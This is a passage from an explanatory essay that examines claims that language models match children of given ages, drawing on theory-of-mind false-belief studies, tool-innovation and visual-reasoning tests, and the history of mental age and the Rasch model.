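He also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, which made eight. Each story had one prompt about the contents and one about the belief, so a task had 16 prompts, and a model had to get all 16 right to solve it. Guessing at random between the two words would solve a task once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts on average.

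Kosinski published the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, in the journal PNAS in 2024. Of the 11 models he tested, the small and old ones solved no tasks, davinci-003 solved 20% and GPT-4 solved 75%. GPT-4 did better on the mislabelled containers (90%) than on the moved objects (60%). The controls and other revisions had lowered davinci-003's score from 90% to 20% and GPT-4's from 95% to 75%.

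Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the cat story one sentence at a time. Once John had put the cat in the basket, GPT-4 gave a probability of almost 100% that he would look for it there. When Mark moved the cat to the box, that probability hardly changed, but GPT-4 now predicted that the cat itself was in the box. So on this story, its answers distinguished where John believed the cat was from where it actually was.

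The comparison with six-year-olds comes from setting GPT-4's 75% beside the average scores in the 178 studies. But as Kosinski acknowledges, his scoring was stricter than is usual with children, who don't normally have to get 16 answers right for a single point. If a model's chance of a right answer were the same for every prompt, and its mistakes were independent of one another, solving 75% of tasks would require it to answer

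0.75^(1/16) ≈ 98%

of prompts correctly. By the same calculation, davinci-003's 20% corresponds to about 90% of prompts. Real mistakes cluster, so these figures are only rough, but they show how much the scoring rule matters. "Like a six-year-old" means here that two percentages matched, although they counted different things. No children took Kosinski's 40 tasks.

### What happened when the bag was transparent

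Soon after the first version appeared, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman altered details in two of Kosinski's stories so that the correct answer changed. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reported that davinci-003 kept giving the old answer, usually with high probability.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer about the character's belief | Probability |
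|---|---|---|
| The bag is made of transparent plastic | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told Sam about the popcorn | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
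| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

The last row counts especially against the claim that the model was tracking beliefs, because Mark put the cat in the box himself. A model that had learned from similar stories that people look for things where they aren't would make this same mistake about Mark.

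The answers also depended on wording. With the transparent bag, davinci-003 completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", but it favoured "popcorn" after "She loves eating". In an earlier draft, Ullman had reported "chocolate" after both phrases. He traced the difference to an extra space between two sentences of his prompt.

Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine correctly answers a hundred questions such as 3 × 7 and then completely fails at 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplying, because the failure suggests that it had memorised the easy answers. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two tasks out of 40, and that a few failures can't show how often a model fails. He added that failing the transparent-bag story might only mean that a model doesn't understand transparency,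 just as children from poor families once failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was.

The evidence favors Ullman's view of davinci-003. Kosinski's control stories are much like some of Ullman's alterations, and when he added them, the model's score fell from 60% to 20%. A model that understood false beliefs would also have to recognize when someone's belief is true. But GPT-4 solved most tasks with the controls included. It also passed the popcorn story about the cousin, which closely resembles the one about the trusted friend, so Ullman's results for the older model don't automatically apply to GPT-4.

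The reply about transparency also has some support. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find out which step went wrong. Their results suggest that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That inference requires knowing about plastic bags, but it also requires understanding that people learn things by seeing them. Failing to make it is therefore a gap in theory of mind, though a smaller one than having no idea of belief.

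### People found the altered stories hard too

Ullman didn't give his stories to people, reasoning that they relied on common sense that even young children have. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, later gave similarly altered stories to 757 people. GPT models again did poorly, but people also failed on half of the alterations. People and models had both been almost perfect on the standard false-belief stories.

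The people still did significantly better than the models. But a wrong answer to one of these stories is weak evidence that someone has no theory of mind, because adults also gave wrong answers and nobody would conclude that about them. They may have stuck to the familiar plot or overlooked what a transparent box lets someone see.

Written stories cause a further difficulty because readers expect a writer to mention things for a reason, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. If a story says that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may suspect that the label matters after all. A child watching someone act out the scene with a real bag wouldn't get that hint. One of Ullman's own stories seems open to this objection. Mark tells John on the phone that he is going to move the cat, but the story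 still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away.

None of these three studies gave the altered stories to children, so we don't know how six-year-olds would do on them. The claim that models fail where a young child would succeed is an untested prediction.

Strachan and colleagues also found a test on which a low score and a high score were both misleading. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The model is then asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, as it is for every story of this type. GPT-4 did badly because it kept replying that the story didn't make this clear. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every question correctly, so it had drawn the right conclusion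 without committing to it. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had scored higher than people on the original question, but further tests suggested that it tended to say that characters didn't know things, whatever the story.

### Why a pass is better evidence about a child

Kosinski argued that if models pass the tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests never measured it, in children or anyone else. Ullman rejected both options, arguing that a test can be good evidence about children but poor evidence about machines, because we always judge an answer with some idea of how it was produced. He notes that children get far less input than language models and that we have reason to think the two are built differently.

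Hu and colleagues illustrate the point with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and watches whether the child touches the dot after seeing it in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, and we would learn nothing from it about how children pass.

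Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the background. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that someone has theory of mind or lacks it, and that anyone who has it passes the test 90% of the time. If hardly anyone could pass without it, say 10%, then after a pass the probability that the person has it is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

If 60% of those without the ability could pass in some other way, the probability is only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. (These figures are invented.) The answers are the same in both cases, but in this one they would be easier to give without the ability.

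A four-year-old has few ways to pass a false-belief test without understanding other minds. She hasn't read hundreds of stories about moved objects, and a year earlier she would probably have given the wrong answer. Her parents may also have noticed her trying to keep a secret or trick her brother, which is further evidence that she understands what others know. A language model may well have seen a great many false-belief stories with their answers, and we can't assume that its other behaviour shows the same understanding.

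Kosinski partly answers this. He agrees that models learned from stories about people with mistaken beliefs, but says that children seem to as well. Children whose families discuss things more tend to do better at these tasks, and people who had little exposure to language acquire the ability late. So learning from stories doesn't prove that the models are using a trick. His controls also make tricks less likely to work, since a memorised answer to the false-belief story would be wrong for the true-belief versions. The controls therefore lower the 60% in the calculation, though nobody knows by how much.

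Other kinds of evidence would bring it down further. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend ruling out alternative explanations one by one and building a case from several lines of evidence, as researchers do with young children and animals. They suggest checking next whether models solve the tasks by associative learning, which means linking things that have often occurred together.

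### Same answers or same method?

By 2025 there were dozens of such tests, but researchers disagreed. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4, by then an old model, did better than adults on statements with six layers of belief and knowledge, in the style of "I think that you believe that she knows". Other studies reported that models failed on stories that looked easy. Ullman and two Harvard colleagues concluded that researchers disagreed partly because they were asking different questions.

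Hu and colleagues describe theory of mind as a mapping from what someone does to the mental state behind it. Researchers can ask whether a model infers the same mental state as a person, or whether it uses the same process to do so. Most of the studies that credit models with theory of mind address the first question. Most of the sceptical ones use altered stories to address the second, so both groups can be right.

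Hu and her co-authors think researchers should focus on the process, since nobody could list every situation in which people reason about minds. They recommend tests that keep a principle constant while changing the situation. One existing test does this with films of characters who take the easiest route to a goal. A model can learn from scenes where a character crosses a bridge over a pit, then has to predict what a character will do at a barrier with a hole in it.

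Hu and her colleagues also describe two ways in which a model can be right for the wrong reasons. The first is guessing from what is usual. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might answer that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are normally kept there. The second is "training away", in which a company updates its model with the examples it got wrong, so that the model passes them without having learned anything more general. Ullman anticipated this problem in 2023, when he acknowledged in a footnote that publishing his stories would probably make later researchers' work harder. If a current model gets the transparent bag story right, it may have learned how transparent bags affect what people know, or it may only have learned the answer from Ullman's paper. Hu and her colleagues therefore recommend testing open models, which stay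 the same once researchers have a copy.

The two questions leave out a third possibility, that a model could keep track of who has seen what by a reliable method of its own, like the imaginary adder that worked with remainders. Altered stories are a good way to expose methods that don't generalise, but they can't show that a reliable method is the same as ours.

### A different order from children's

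*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) covers much more than false beliefs. It tested 22 models on 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, based on 46 kinds of task, most of them from psychology. The best models of late 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, got more than 80% right overall. Scores were mostly close to 100% on the kinds of task used in earlier tests of models, so those tasks no longer distinguish between strong models.

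The researchers also chose tasks that children master in a known order. One of the earliest tests whether children understand that other people have different tastes. In the original experiment, 18-month-olds gave an adult the broccoli she seemed to enjoy, although they preferred crackers themselves. Children next learn that someone who has looked inside a container knows what it holds. Much later, they realise that people can hide what they feel.

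Many of the models did better on the tasks children learn later than on the earlier ones. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71% on six tasks, in the order children learn them. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on the task about seeing and knowing. The transparent-bag story depends on a similar link between seeing and knowing, so a weakness that Ullman exposed in 2023 may have partly remained at the end of 2025.

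Some of these scores are lower than the 25% that guessing would produce on questions with four options. Qwen's 5% means that it was drawn to a particular wrong answer or had trouble with the format. The same may be true of the tasks about what another person can see, where the median score was around 20%, although the human annotators agreed on the answers. The models also had to answer with a letter without writing out any steps, which may have made it much harder to imagine a room from somebody else's chair.

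Tong and colleagues conclude that models probably have a "simulated" theory of mind, which comes from patterns in language instead of from perception and a body. But they tested no children and took the order in which children develop these abilities from earlier research, and a model's scores on one day don't show the order in which it learned things. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that tasks that are easy for a toddler can be harder for a model than tasks that are difficult for a five-year-old. A model that passes a six-year-old's test may therefore still lack some abilities that a three-year-old has, though that is no reason to deny the abilities it does have. Models released since then may score quite differently.

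### Three claims that need different evidence

To compare scores, researchers need to give children and models the same questions and mark them by the same rule. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023) came closer to this than Kosinski did. It directly compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10 on harder tests, such as stories about what one person thinks another believes. Hu and colleagues report that models trained to follow instructions could outperform the children. The claim about scores was true of some models and some tests by 2023.

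Showing that a model understands false belief requires new stories that vary who saw what, with separate questions to check that the test-taker understands things like transparency. It also requires results from people on the same stories, because adults made unexpected mistakes. By this standard, davinci-003 lacked a general understanding of false belief. GPT-4 had at least a partial understanding, because it passed most of Kosinski's controls, but it was less reliable than people when the stories changed in other ways.

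To learn how a model arrives at its answers, researchers have to look inside the network. A 2023 study by Jamali and others found that the internal activity of language models carries information about whether a character's belief is true or false, but this doesn't show that the models use that information to answer. To test that, researchers could change the part of the activity that seems to record whether John saw Mark move the cat. If the model then predicted that John would look in the box, and still answered correctly where the cat was, that would be good evidence that it works out John's belief from what he has seen.

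## Which problems do young children solve better than models?

Psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), at the University of California, Berkeley, gave children and language models the same practical problems, such as drawing a circle without a compass, and the children did better. *Imitation versus Innovation* concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough to find new uses for tools. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* made the stronger claim that models "do not innovate".

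### A circle without a compass

In the circle problem, the choices are a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom and a stove. People often keep a ruler with a compass and mention the two together, but a ruler can't guide a pencil round a curve. The teapot looks nothing like a compass, but you can trace around its base. To choose it, you have to set aside what usually goes with a compass and look for something with a round edge. The stove isn't associated with a compass and doesn't help you draw a circle.

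The researchers also asked an easier question, which of the same objects goes best with a compass, and the expected answer is the ruler. They called this the imitation task and the circle problem the innovation task. The participants were 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. The researchers gave the models the three options in all six possible orders, because the order could change the answer. The journal version, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, reports the models' scores.

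| | What goes best with the tool? | What could replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023) | 70% | 58% |
| Flan-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Guessing would score 33%. Davinci-003 scored 9%, presumably because it kept choosing objects like the ruler, as we would expect from a system that goes by which words appear together. GPT-4 can't have relied only on that, since it chose the useful object three times out of four.

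The children's lead over GPT-4 is also less certain than the headline suggests. The standard error was 3.17 points for the children and 4.27 for GPT-4, so if the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(3.17² + 4.27²) ≈ 5.3 points.

The gap of 9.3 points is about 1.7 standard errors, slightly less than the 2 that researchers usually look for. This is only a rough check, because repeated answers from one model aren't like answers from different children. The 26-point gap between the children and GPT-3.5-turbo is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

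### Is choosing a teapot an innovation?

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik use "imitation" for passing on existing knowledge, and "innovation" for producing new knowledge through contact with the world. They regard models as cultural technologies, like libraries, that are very good at imitation. They also use models to find out what people could learn by imitation. If a model trained on other people's text can do something, that ability can come from text. If it can't, people may have to learn it through contact with the world.

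This is a useful way to think about models, but the tool task doesn't isolate innovation. Asking what goes best with a compass measures association, and copying involves more than association. For example, the researchers describe how children who copy an adult leave out actions that look like mistakes.

Choosing from three objects is also much easier for young children than building a tool from scratch, which is why the researchers used a list. *Lomekwi* (2026), which studies how models discover tools, cites research showing that children can reliably use a demonstrated tool years before they can invent an equivalent one. In the Berkeley task, the child also doesn't have to notice that she needs a substitute, because the question makes that clear.

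A child or a model could pass this task by remembering a use that someone else discovered. Tracing round objects is a common craft tip, so a model may have read it, and a child may have drawn round a cup. Another problem, which involves using a plant pot in place of the sleeve that protects your hand from a hot drink, is probably less familiar. The task does still separate what an object can do from what it usually goes with.

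### Wigs, swimming caps and cucumbers

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 new problems of this kind for *Reasoning about Affordances* and made them harder by adding a second object that goes with the missing tool. One problem was to sweep the floor without a broom, and the answer was a wig. GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, giving the reason that it isn't a cleaning tool. GPT-4o always chose it, because the hair could work like bristles. When the problem was to carry water without a glass, GPT-3.5 rejected a swimming cap because people wear it to keep water out. GPT-4o's reasoning was that the same cap, turned upside down, would keep water in.

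When GPT-4o had to name an object immediately, it scored about 12 points below the 100 adults in the first experiment. When told to evaluate each object first, it scored 85%, within a point of the adults. The Berkeley researchers hadn't tried such a prompt. As with the grammar questions that Hu and Frank studied, part of the original gap may have come from how the researchers asked the question.

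Some differences remained on the new problems. When Gjerde and colleagues increased the number of options to nine, adults scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 71%, though GPT-4o didn't get the step-by-step prompt in that version. Both GPT models also did very badly when they had to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The right answer is a ruler, which 80% of adults chose, but the models tended to choose a peeler because a ruler isn't sharp. The researchers suggest that, without ever handling such objects, it may be hard to learn that a thin, hard edge will go through something soft.

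No children attempted these 20 problems. Children scored below adults in 2023, which suggests that a model that matches adults would probably match children too.

A model can also pick the right object without identifying what makes it suitable. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models about 14,000 tasks that required them to repurpose an object and name the part and property that make it work. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. The models often picked a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to get these details right. They did worse on rare uses than on common ones, and increasing model size soon stopped improving performance.

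These results make GPT-4o's success on a short list look less general. But Qian and colleagues built the answers with help from a language model, so some answers the test counts as wrong might work in practice. They also compared models only with one another, and a five-year-old might find it just as hard to name the relevant part of the key.

### What sets off the machine?

The causal task avoids the problem of remembered answers by using a computer version of the blicket machine, which plays music when the right blocks are on it. The Berkeley group let children explore it freely, and even four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to start the machine.

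A single blicket starts the music on some machines, while others need a combination. Psychologists call a general rule of this kind an "overhypothesis" because it determines which more specific hypotheses are worth considering. Suppose the red and blue blocks each do nothing alone but start the music together. This machine needs a combination, so if the green block also does nothing alone, it could still be a blicket. On a machine that needs only one blicket, the same observation would prove that the green block isn't one. A child who has learned the general rule can therefore draw the right conclusion from later evidence.

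The models received the children's observations in words, for example that the red and blue blocks together had started the machine. They then had to answer questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, didn't produce the correct general rules. They had the same evidence as the children and didn't have to decide what to try, so they failed at drawing conclusions from the evidence. But the children had chosen the trials themselves, perhaps to answer questions they already had in mind.

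The researchers also tested two programs that learn by trial and error, after training them on every possible general rule. Both remained "extremely limited in comparison". Learning by acting was therefore not enough on its own, although the group attributes the language models' failures to learning from text without acting on the world.

*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* gives no percentages for the causal task, so we can't tell from it how far behind the models were. It also reports that some systems cited the group's earlier articles on blickets as sources for their answers. The models, unlike the children, therefore already had some familiarity with the machine. Researchers who repeat the experiment with current models will need to change the machine, or at least its name.

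### Which picture shows the same change?

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures to test reasoning by analogy. A child sees an object change in size, colour, number or direction, and then must find the same change in a different object. For example, if two toy ducks become three, she should choose the pair of pictures in which one more cup appears, not the pair in which the cups turn red.

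The researchers asked three questions about each change:

1. What changed, for instance the number or the colour?
2. How did it change, for instance by one more or two more?
3. Which of three new pairs of pictures shows the same change?

Forty-two children aged three to five each did ten of these puzzles. The researchers also tested four vision-language models, the newest and strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. Three of the models did better than the children at identifying that a colour had changed or that an object had turned. But the models did worse on the second question and worse again on the third, while the children stayed well above chance throughout. On that last question, o1 did best with colour and size but did worse than the children on number and mirror images.

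The children had some advantages. They got a practice puzzle with feedback, and the researchers excluded anyone who still failed it after three attempts. The first two questions also helped, since another 20 children did worse without them. But when the researchers gave the models two solved examples of each kind of change, the models' scores didn't improve, so the unequal practice is less of a worry here than in the study of nested sentences.

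In a harder version of the puzzles for adults, with changes such as doubling the number of objects, none of the ten children tested did better than chance.

### Four questions out of twenty

*BabyVision* covers a wider range of visual puzzles, such as mazes, tangled lines, hidden blocks and shape matching. Sixteen adults answered all 388 questions and averaged 94.1%. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues reported the following scores from their own tests.

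| | All questions | Counting stacked blocks | Mazes | Judging which lines connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 50% | 20.5% | 30% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 16% | 15% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 9% | 8% | 0% |

Twenty children in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from a single school population, took only 20 of the questions. Each group had one 45-minute class period. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

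The average three-year-old scored lower than Gemini and more than 20 points lower than the average six-year-old, so the claim that three-year-olds solve these tasks effortlessly doesn't match the children's results. Perhaps some tasks were too hard for them, or 45 minutes of puzzles was too long.

On a test of 20 questions, 20 points is four questions. A test-taker who would get half of all such questions right in the long run will typically vary by

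√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 11 points

from one set of 20 to another. The average of 20 children is steadier, but it still depends on which questions the researchers chose. The larger gap between adults and models, on all 388 questions, is much more secure. It just doesn't tell us where children would fall.

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024), Li, Gao and colleagues looked for a common cause of such failures. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke had proposed that people are born with simple ways of representing objects, space, number and other agents, which she called core knowledge. To test whether models lack this knowledge, Li's team wrote questions about 12 concepts from developmental research and gave them to 230 models, using 11 different prompts with each model.

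The models did worse on these basic abilities than on more advanced ones, and larger models improved less on the basic abilities, or not at all. Li and colleagues concluded from another controlled test that larger models relied on shortcuts instead of coming closer to real understanding. Psychologists disagree about how much core knowledge is inborn, but the pattern in the models' scores doesn't depend on that. The comparison with children is less direct than in *KiVA* because it relies on earlier research about what children know.

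### Poor eyesight or poor reasoning?

A model that fails a picture puzzle may have misread the picture or reasoned incorrectly about it. Researchers can test which by giving the model the same problem in words. If it then succeeds, its reasoning was good enough and its image processing was probably at fault.

Gjerde and colleagues did this with their tool problems. They always described the task in words, but presented the four objects either as words or as photographs.

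| | Objects in words | Objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, evaluating each object first | 86% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, evaluating each object first | 81% | 60% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28 points lower when pictures replaced the words, so much of its difficulty with the pictures came from processing images. GPT-4o did about equally well with both. Poor image processing can't explain the failures of 2023, because the models in the Berkeley study were given the tool problems in words and still chose the ruler.

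A tool problem only requires recognising an object such as a teapot, but many *BabyVision* puzzles depend on fine detail. A model that can recognise a teapot may still be unable to follow one thin line across several others. In one puzzle, lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini began along the correct line from the cup but switched to another at a crossing, so its answer had two of the bins swapped.

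Researchers could put the block puzzles into words by giving the height of each column. If the heights are 3, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1, there are 10 blocks. A model that adds these numbers correctly but miscounts the blocks in the picture has failed to work out the heights, including those of partly hidden columns. The tangled lines are harder to put into words, because describing where each line goes would give away the answer.

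In *KiVA*, the models often failed to choose the right pictures for number, rotation and mirror images even after the researchers told them the correct rule in words. So they had difficulty with more than working out the rule. They may have been unable to apply it or to see which pictures followed it.

A further set of puzzles, in which nothing had changed, helps to decide between these. o1 correctly answered that nothing had changed, but it had trouble picking the pair in which the new object also stayed the same when the wrong answers involved a mirror image or a change in number. Because the rule was so simple, o1 probably wasn't detecting those differences reliably. It also did better with colour, size and number when the pictures came as separate images instead of one combined image, but this didn't help with rotation or mirror images.

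The *BabyVision* results also suggest that more reasoning wouldn't be enough. The largest version of Qwen3-VL, an open model, scored 22.2% when it reasoned at length and 19.5% when it didn't. Chen and colleagues think that models lose detail by turning shapes into words, so they gave image-generating models a version of the test in which the answer is a drawing. The best of these scored 18.3% overall and solved none of the mazes. The maze result suggests that having to answer in words isn't the main problem, although these were different models and drawing accurately is a separate skill.

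Good scores on harder picture tests don't rule out poor visual perception. Gemini 3 Pro got 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images such as diagrams. But an earlier study found that models could get 42.9% on the same test without seeing the images, so a model may not need to perceive them in much detail to score well.

Most of the gap on *BabyVision* therefore seems to come from models' difficulty getting information out of pictures. The early tool failures came from how models chose between objects they had only read about. Similar gaps can have different causes, so better image processing would close only some of them.

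### How long does "yet" last?

The full title of the 2023 paper ends with what models "Cannot (Yet)" do, and its result on tools began to change before journal publication. The May 2023 preprint didn't include GPT-4 and described models as "much less capable than both adults and children". The journal version added GPT-4, described models as "less capable than humans", and stressed that GPT-4 was still less innovative than adults. Within two years of the preprint, GPT-4o matched adults on new problems when it considered each object first.

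The Association for Psychological Science left out the "yet" when it publicized the study in *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*. There, Yiu said that models "cannot expand, create, change, abandon, evaluate, and improve on conventional wisdom" as a young human can. This claim is much broader than a nine-point gap on a multiple-choice test could support.

Findings like this tend to become outdated, partly because of how researchers choose their tests. To show what models lack, researchers look for tasks that current models fail. Later models are different, and some will do better even if nobody trains them for the task. The task may also enter their training text once it is published.

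| Problem | Latest result | State of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a substitute tool from four objects | GPT-4o level with adults in 2025, if it evaluates each object first | Closed with adults; untested with children |
| Choosing from nine objects | GPT-3.5 was 44 points behind adults, GPT-4o 8 | Narrowed |
| Saying that a colour has changed or an object has turned | Three of four models ahead of children aged 3 to 5 | Closed |
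| Finding the same change in number, or the same mirror image | o1, from December 2024, behind those children | Open when last measured |
| *BabyVision*'s 20 questions for children | Gemini 3 Pro Preview ahead of age 3, about 20 points behind age 6, in January 2026 | Closed with age 3 for one model; open with age 6 |
| Counting stacked blocks | Best model 20.5%, adults 100%, in January 2026 | Open with adults |
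| Working out what sets off a machine | Models from 2023 or earlier failed; no percentages | Unclear |

*KiVA* and *BabyVision* report their own measurements. *KiVA* tested models up to o1 and *BabyVision* tested models up to January 2026, so the gaps marked as open may have narrowed since. Size alone is unlikely to have closed them. Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters scored only about 8 points more than the version with 4 billion. But Gemini scored 15 points more than its nearest rival, and Chen and colleagues suggest that changes in design or training may improve scores more than size does.

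Researchers can still be right about the models they tested after a later model closes the gap. If davinci-003 chose tools by association, GPT-4o's performance doesn't change that. The later model may also have learned to solve a particular kind of problem without gaining the broader ability the researchers had in mind. The *CreativityBench* results suggest that this partly happened with tools, because models that picked a suitable object often couldn't explain which part of it would do the job.

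But a closed gap counts against some versions of the diagnosis. Gopnik told Big Think that to innovate, AI systems would need "some kind of embodied active, curious intervention and experimentation on the real world". GPT-4o had no body, yet it chose substitute tools about as well as adults did. By the reasoning in the 2023 paper, that means a system can learn from text and images to choose them. Defenders of the diagnosis can fairly object that choosing from a list isn't really innovation, but that objection applies equally to the children's 85% score.

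The causal task would be a better test of what Gopnik and her colleagues had in mind. A model would have to choose its own trials on a machine that works by a rule it hasn't read about, and use what it learned to start a second machine. If models trained mainly on text and images could do this as reliably as four-year-olds, that would be strong evidence that models don't need the kind of experience children have to discover how something works.

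## Can a model be given a child's age?

Gemini 3 Pro did very well on college-level questions about images, but worse than six-year-olds on *BabyVision*'s puzzles. Any single age would badly misrepresent its performance on one of those tests. Psychologists give children a single "mental age", the age at which the average child gets the same score. Mental age is useful for children because their abilities mostly grow together, and researchers can check whether models' abilities do too.

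### Where mental age comes from

In October 1904, France's education minister set up a commission on schooling for children who couldn't keep up in ordinary classes. The commission decided that no child should go to a special class without an examination, but it didn't say what the examiner should ask. Alfred Binet, a psychologist, and Théodore Simon, a physician, designed tests for this examination. In *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, the 1916 English edition of their papers, Binet and Simon describe how loosely doctors used diagnoses such as "imbecile" and "idiot", citing one child who had four certificates with four different diagnoses.

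Binet and Simon arranged their 1905 tests from easy to hard. In 1908 they assigned each item to an age, so an examiner could say that a nine-year-old had done as well as an average six-year-old. Henry Goddard, who edited the English edition, at first found this way of grading intelligence "too easy, too simple". He changed his mind when the results for children at his institution agreed with what the staff already knew about them.

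In *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, William Stern divides mental age by actual age to get the intelligence quotient, or IQ. A nine-year-old with a mental age of six has an IQ of 6/9, or about 0.67 (later writers multiplied by 100). A model has no comparable age to divide by, so only the mental age could apply to it.

Two assumptions make mental age informative. One is that abilities rise together, so a child who is ahead in vocabulary is probably ahead in arithmetic too. The other is that test items keep roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone, so a child who passes the items for age eight will nearly always pass those for age five. Neither assumption holds perfectly, since a bright child with dyslexia may read like a much younger one, and the order of some items depends on what schools teach first. But most children fit the pattern closely enough that we can learn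 a good deal about them from one number.

Even for children, a mental age means less than it seems to. Michell (2012) reports in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* that Binet said his scale didn't measure intelligence and only classified people within a hierarchy of intellectual qualities. On that view, the step from five to six needn't be the same size as the step from nine to ten, or even involve the same kind of change. *Binet's Error* presents a stronger objection, that the mechanisms that make children of the same age differ are not the ones that make a child improve as she grows. If so, a nine-year-old with a mental age of six isn't much like a six-year-old, and we have even less reason to expect a model with the same score to be like one.

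### Equal totals that no single ability explains

The formula that links a child's ability to her chance of a right answer, called the Rasch model, states the assumption about difficulty exactly:

P(correct) = e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ)).

Each test-taker has one ability θ, and each item has one difficulty δ, which is the same for everybody. In the invented example below, ten addition items have difficulty −1 and ten fraction items have difficulty 1. A child of ability 0 and a language model both take the test.

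| | Addition (δ = −1) | Fractions (δ = 1) | Expected total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 73% | 27% | 10 |
| Language model | 27% | 73% | 10 |

When everyone takes the same items, the Rasch model estimates ability from the total score alone, so it gives the child and the language model the same θ of 0. If that is the ability of an average seven-year-old, both get a mental age of seven. But with a θ of 0, the Rasch model predicts that the language model will get 73% on addition, 46 points too high, and 27% on fractions, 46 points too low.

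No other θ would fit. The log odds of a right answer are θ − δ, so the gap in log odds between an addition item and a fraction item is

(θ − δ₁) − (θ − δ₂) = δ₂ − δ₁ = 2

whatever the value of θ. More ability raises both scores, but it can't reverse their order. The language model's addition results alone would require a θ of −2, and its fraction results alone a θ of 2.

Researchers could estimate a separate set of difficulties for language models, and these would describe the model in the example well. But the model's θ would then be on a different scale from the child's, and the ages belong to the children's scale.

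The example exaggerates a real difference that Tan and colleagues found between children and models. It is less clear how common such reversals are across abilities. Shah and Varma point out that psychologists who study human intelligence focus on how scores on different tests correlate, but researchers have paid almost no attention to such correlations in language models.

### One model, aged under 3 to over 21

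In *HumBEL*, Sicilia, Gates and Alikhani (2024) gave a version of GPT-3.5 parts of a clinical language exam for people aged 5 to 21. A licensed speech-language pathologist assessed the answers. The table shows the results for one of their prompts, which presented each item as a question to a student.

| Subtest | Score | Age equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a sentence | 96% | Over 21 |
| Make a sentence from given words | 85% | 12 years 7 months |
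| Pick the two words that go together best | 28% | 5 years 3 months |
| The same word items, without the stopping rule | 50% | 7 years 5 months |
| Social use of language | 39% | Under 3 |

The stopping rule ends the word subtest after four wrong answers in a row. This spares a child a long run of failures and lowers her score only slightly, because the later items are harder. GPT-3.5 missed easy pairs, such as "shirt" and "jacket", but got hard ones right, such as "copious" and "teem". (These examples are adapted because the publisher protects the real items.) When the researchers used the exam's exact wording, the model scored 3% with the rule and 50% without it.

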